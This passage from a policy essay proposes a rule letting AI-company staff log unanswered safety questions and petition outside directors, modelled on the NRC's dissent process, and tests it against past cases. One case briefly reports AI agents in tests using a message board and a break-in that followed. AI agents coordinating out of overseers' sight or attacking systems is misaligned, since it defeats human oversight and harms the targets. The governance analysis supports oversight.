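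Hiding the running total also spares the last few signers the pressure they face in the House. An executive who doesn't know whether a petition has one signature or nine has no obvious person to pressure. But employees can't see how close they are to succeeding, so some petitions may fail because the last few potential signers thought the cause was hopeless.

No seal will perfectly hide who signed in a group of 40. If the proposal concerns biological weapons and the company has four biologists, their manager will have a good idea who signed. Employees also have to trust the agent, so the directors should hire the agent, and the executives should not be able to end the contract.

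### Why the question must leave the executive's hands

The House model of agenda control shows why provision 7 is the most important part of the draft. In an example on the same line from 0 to 10, the status quo is at 3, a proposed safeguard is at 6, and the chief executive's ideal is 4. He appoints a safety committee with the same ideal, so it prefers the status quo and does not act on the safeguard.

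Suppose the staff can discharge the committee, but the question then returns to the chief executive. He is 1 away from the status quo and 2 away from the safeguard, so he rejects the safeguard. The staff have collected ten signatures and taken a risk, but have learned nothing they couldn't already infer from the committee's silence.

If the question goes instead to directors whose middle member has an ideal of 5, that member is 1 away from the safeguard and 2 away from the status quo, so the directors adopt the safeguard. They only have to be on the other side of 4.5 from the chief executive some of the time. They don't have to be keener on safety than the staff, or even agree with the staff in most cases. If their middle member is also at 4, they reject the safeguard, but they at least give reasons.

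The NRC's procedure has this flaw at the first stage, where the decision goes to the head of the office whose position the employee disputes. An appeal goes to someone more senior, which partly corrects the flaw. A developer could skip the first stage.

At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee is the natural body to decide, since it has no employees on it. But the nonprofit's full board can probably overrule it by a simple majority, so the company would also need to protect the committee's vote. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer make most of the decisions, but a committee of outside directors elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust would be a better choice. Google would need a committee of outside directors at Alphabet, because senior Google managers sit on its AGI Futures Council, which disqualifies it.

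### Running the rule on the earlier cases

The rule best fits the case of OpenAI's text watermark, which was reportedly ready by about the summer of 2023. If somebody had logged the question "Should ChatGPT mark its text?" on 1 July, a report would have been due on 31 July. With ten signatures by mid-August, the directors would have had to vote or set a final date by the end of that month, more than three years before OpenAI announced textGrain. A reply that OpenAI was researching alternatives would not have counted as an answer.

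The directors might well have said no, because nearly 30% of users in the survey said they would use ChatGPT less if it were watermarked. Supporters of the watermark would then have known the reason and could have come back with better evidence. The rule might have run into two practical problems. The engineers who built the tool would have had to be on the list of eligible employees, because colleagues who worked on biological weapons risks may not have cared much about cheating in schools. And the Safety and Security Committee did not exist until May 2024, so the question would have gone to the directors who were not employees.

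Under the rule, employees could have logged the watermark proposal themselves. This matters because nobody is known to have formally referred it, so a rule limited to questions executives chose to refer would not have covered it.

The rule would not have helped Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, who wanted Google to release their chatbot. Google's executives kept answering them, so no report was overdue, and as product developers they would not have been eligible to use the rule. They wanted to appeal a settled decision, which is closer to what the NRC's DPO provides. A company should be wary of giving product teams that right over releases, since they already have plenty of ways to push for a release.

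The draft rule would have been too slow for the two Google reviewers who recommended against releasing Bard. It gives a committee 30 days, and Bard launched at most three weeks after their evaluation. More importantly, the reviewers had reported, and they complained that their manager had removed the recommendation. The NRC's rule about enclosing the file would have helped more, because the senior leaders would have received the reviewers' own words along with the manager's version.

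The disputes over OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board were about bypassing the board, which a petition can't fix, but the log would still have been useful. An employee who heard about the early GPT-4 tests in India could have looked for an entry, found none, and asked why. With GPT-4 Turbo, someone could have logged the question of whether the model needed review, so the answer wouldn't have depended on one executive's account of what a lawyer had told him.

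The rule would have been too slow to stop the Hugging Face break-in, even on generous assumptions. Suppose the team that noticed the agents' message board in late May had understood the danger and, on 26 May, logged a request to stop the tests. A report would have been due on 25 June. If ten people had signed the petition as soon as it opened on 26 June, the directors would have had to vote by 10 July, the day the attack began. Nobody is known to have made such a request, because the staff who saw the warnings did not understand what they meant.

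An emergency needs a deadline of minutes or hours, with the activity stopped while somebody investigates, as in OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alarms. Under the NRC's 2023 directive, the programme manager alerts senior management about any filing that appears to involve an immediate danger to the public, without waiting for a panel.

So the rule is for slow problems, such as a safeguard that an engineer proposed in January and nobody has answered by June, or a known fault in a product that the company keeps selling while a committee studies it. These problems are less dramatic than a break-in, but they are the ones a company can delay acting on without outsiders noticing.

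### Objections

The most obvious worry is that a log of unresolved safety questions would help a thief or a hostile government. Even a title such as "Can the new model help make this particular virus?" could be dangerous, so the log needs vague titles, with the details in a separate file that only people with clearance can open. The NRC similarly lists the subject of a pending DPO on its internal website but restricts the documents to people who need them. The outside agent would need only the entry's number and the list of eligible employees. A leak would still be possible, but the 40 people on the list would mostly know the company's secrets already.

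Some reviewers would probably also write less frankly if they knew that directors, and perhaps one day a court, would read their papers. Harrison offers a little evidence against this. The US Food and Drug Administration, which has its own procedure for scientific disagreements, reportedly got better results in staff surveys after it made differing opinions much more visible. But surveys measure how staff feel about the process, not how candid their reports are.

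Executives might respond more simply, by discussing awkward questions aloud and never referring them to the committee in writing. Employees' right to log their own proposals limits this only if they know about the problem, and a company determined to avoid a paper trail can usually do so.

A harder objection is that deadlines could cut short honest research. Testing whether a model helps an amateur make a pathogen may take months, and a committee that has to report in 30 days may guess. The NRC directive warned against a "schedule-driven process" for this reason. The draft's extension and final date together give the reviewer at least three months if the directors agree. If the research needs longer, the directors can still make an interim decision, such as keeping a model on hold until the tests finish or adding a temporary safeguard to a product already on sale.

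If the log fills up and the company hires nobody, the reviewers will be overworked, every report will be late, and the staff could petition about all of them. The directors could then tell from the petitions that the committee needs more people.

Finally, directors may not understand the question. Most of them are not machine learning researchers, and 14 days gives them little time to learn the field. They can hire an expert, and they will have the reviewer's papers. They could also use a panel like the NRC's, with three specialists, one of them nominated by the petitioners, as long as it started work when the petition opened and didn't wait for the tenth signature.

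But many stalled questions are not especially technical by the time they stall. OpenAI knew how well its watermark worked and roughly how many users disliked the idea. It still had to decide whether to accept losing some customers in order to help teachers, and a director is at least as well placed to answer that as an engineer. When the disagreement is technical, such as whether a test shows that a model is dangerous, the directors are more likely to get it wrong. They should probably then keep the release on hold and pay for another test. Both cost the company money, but a hold is much easier to reverse than a release.
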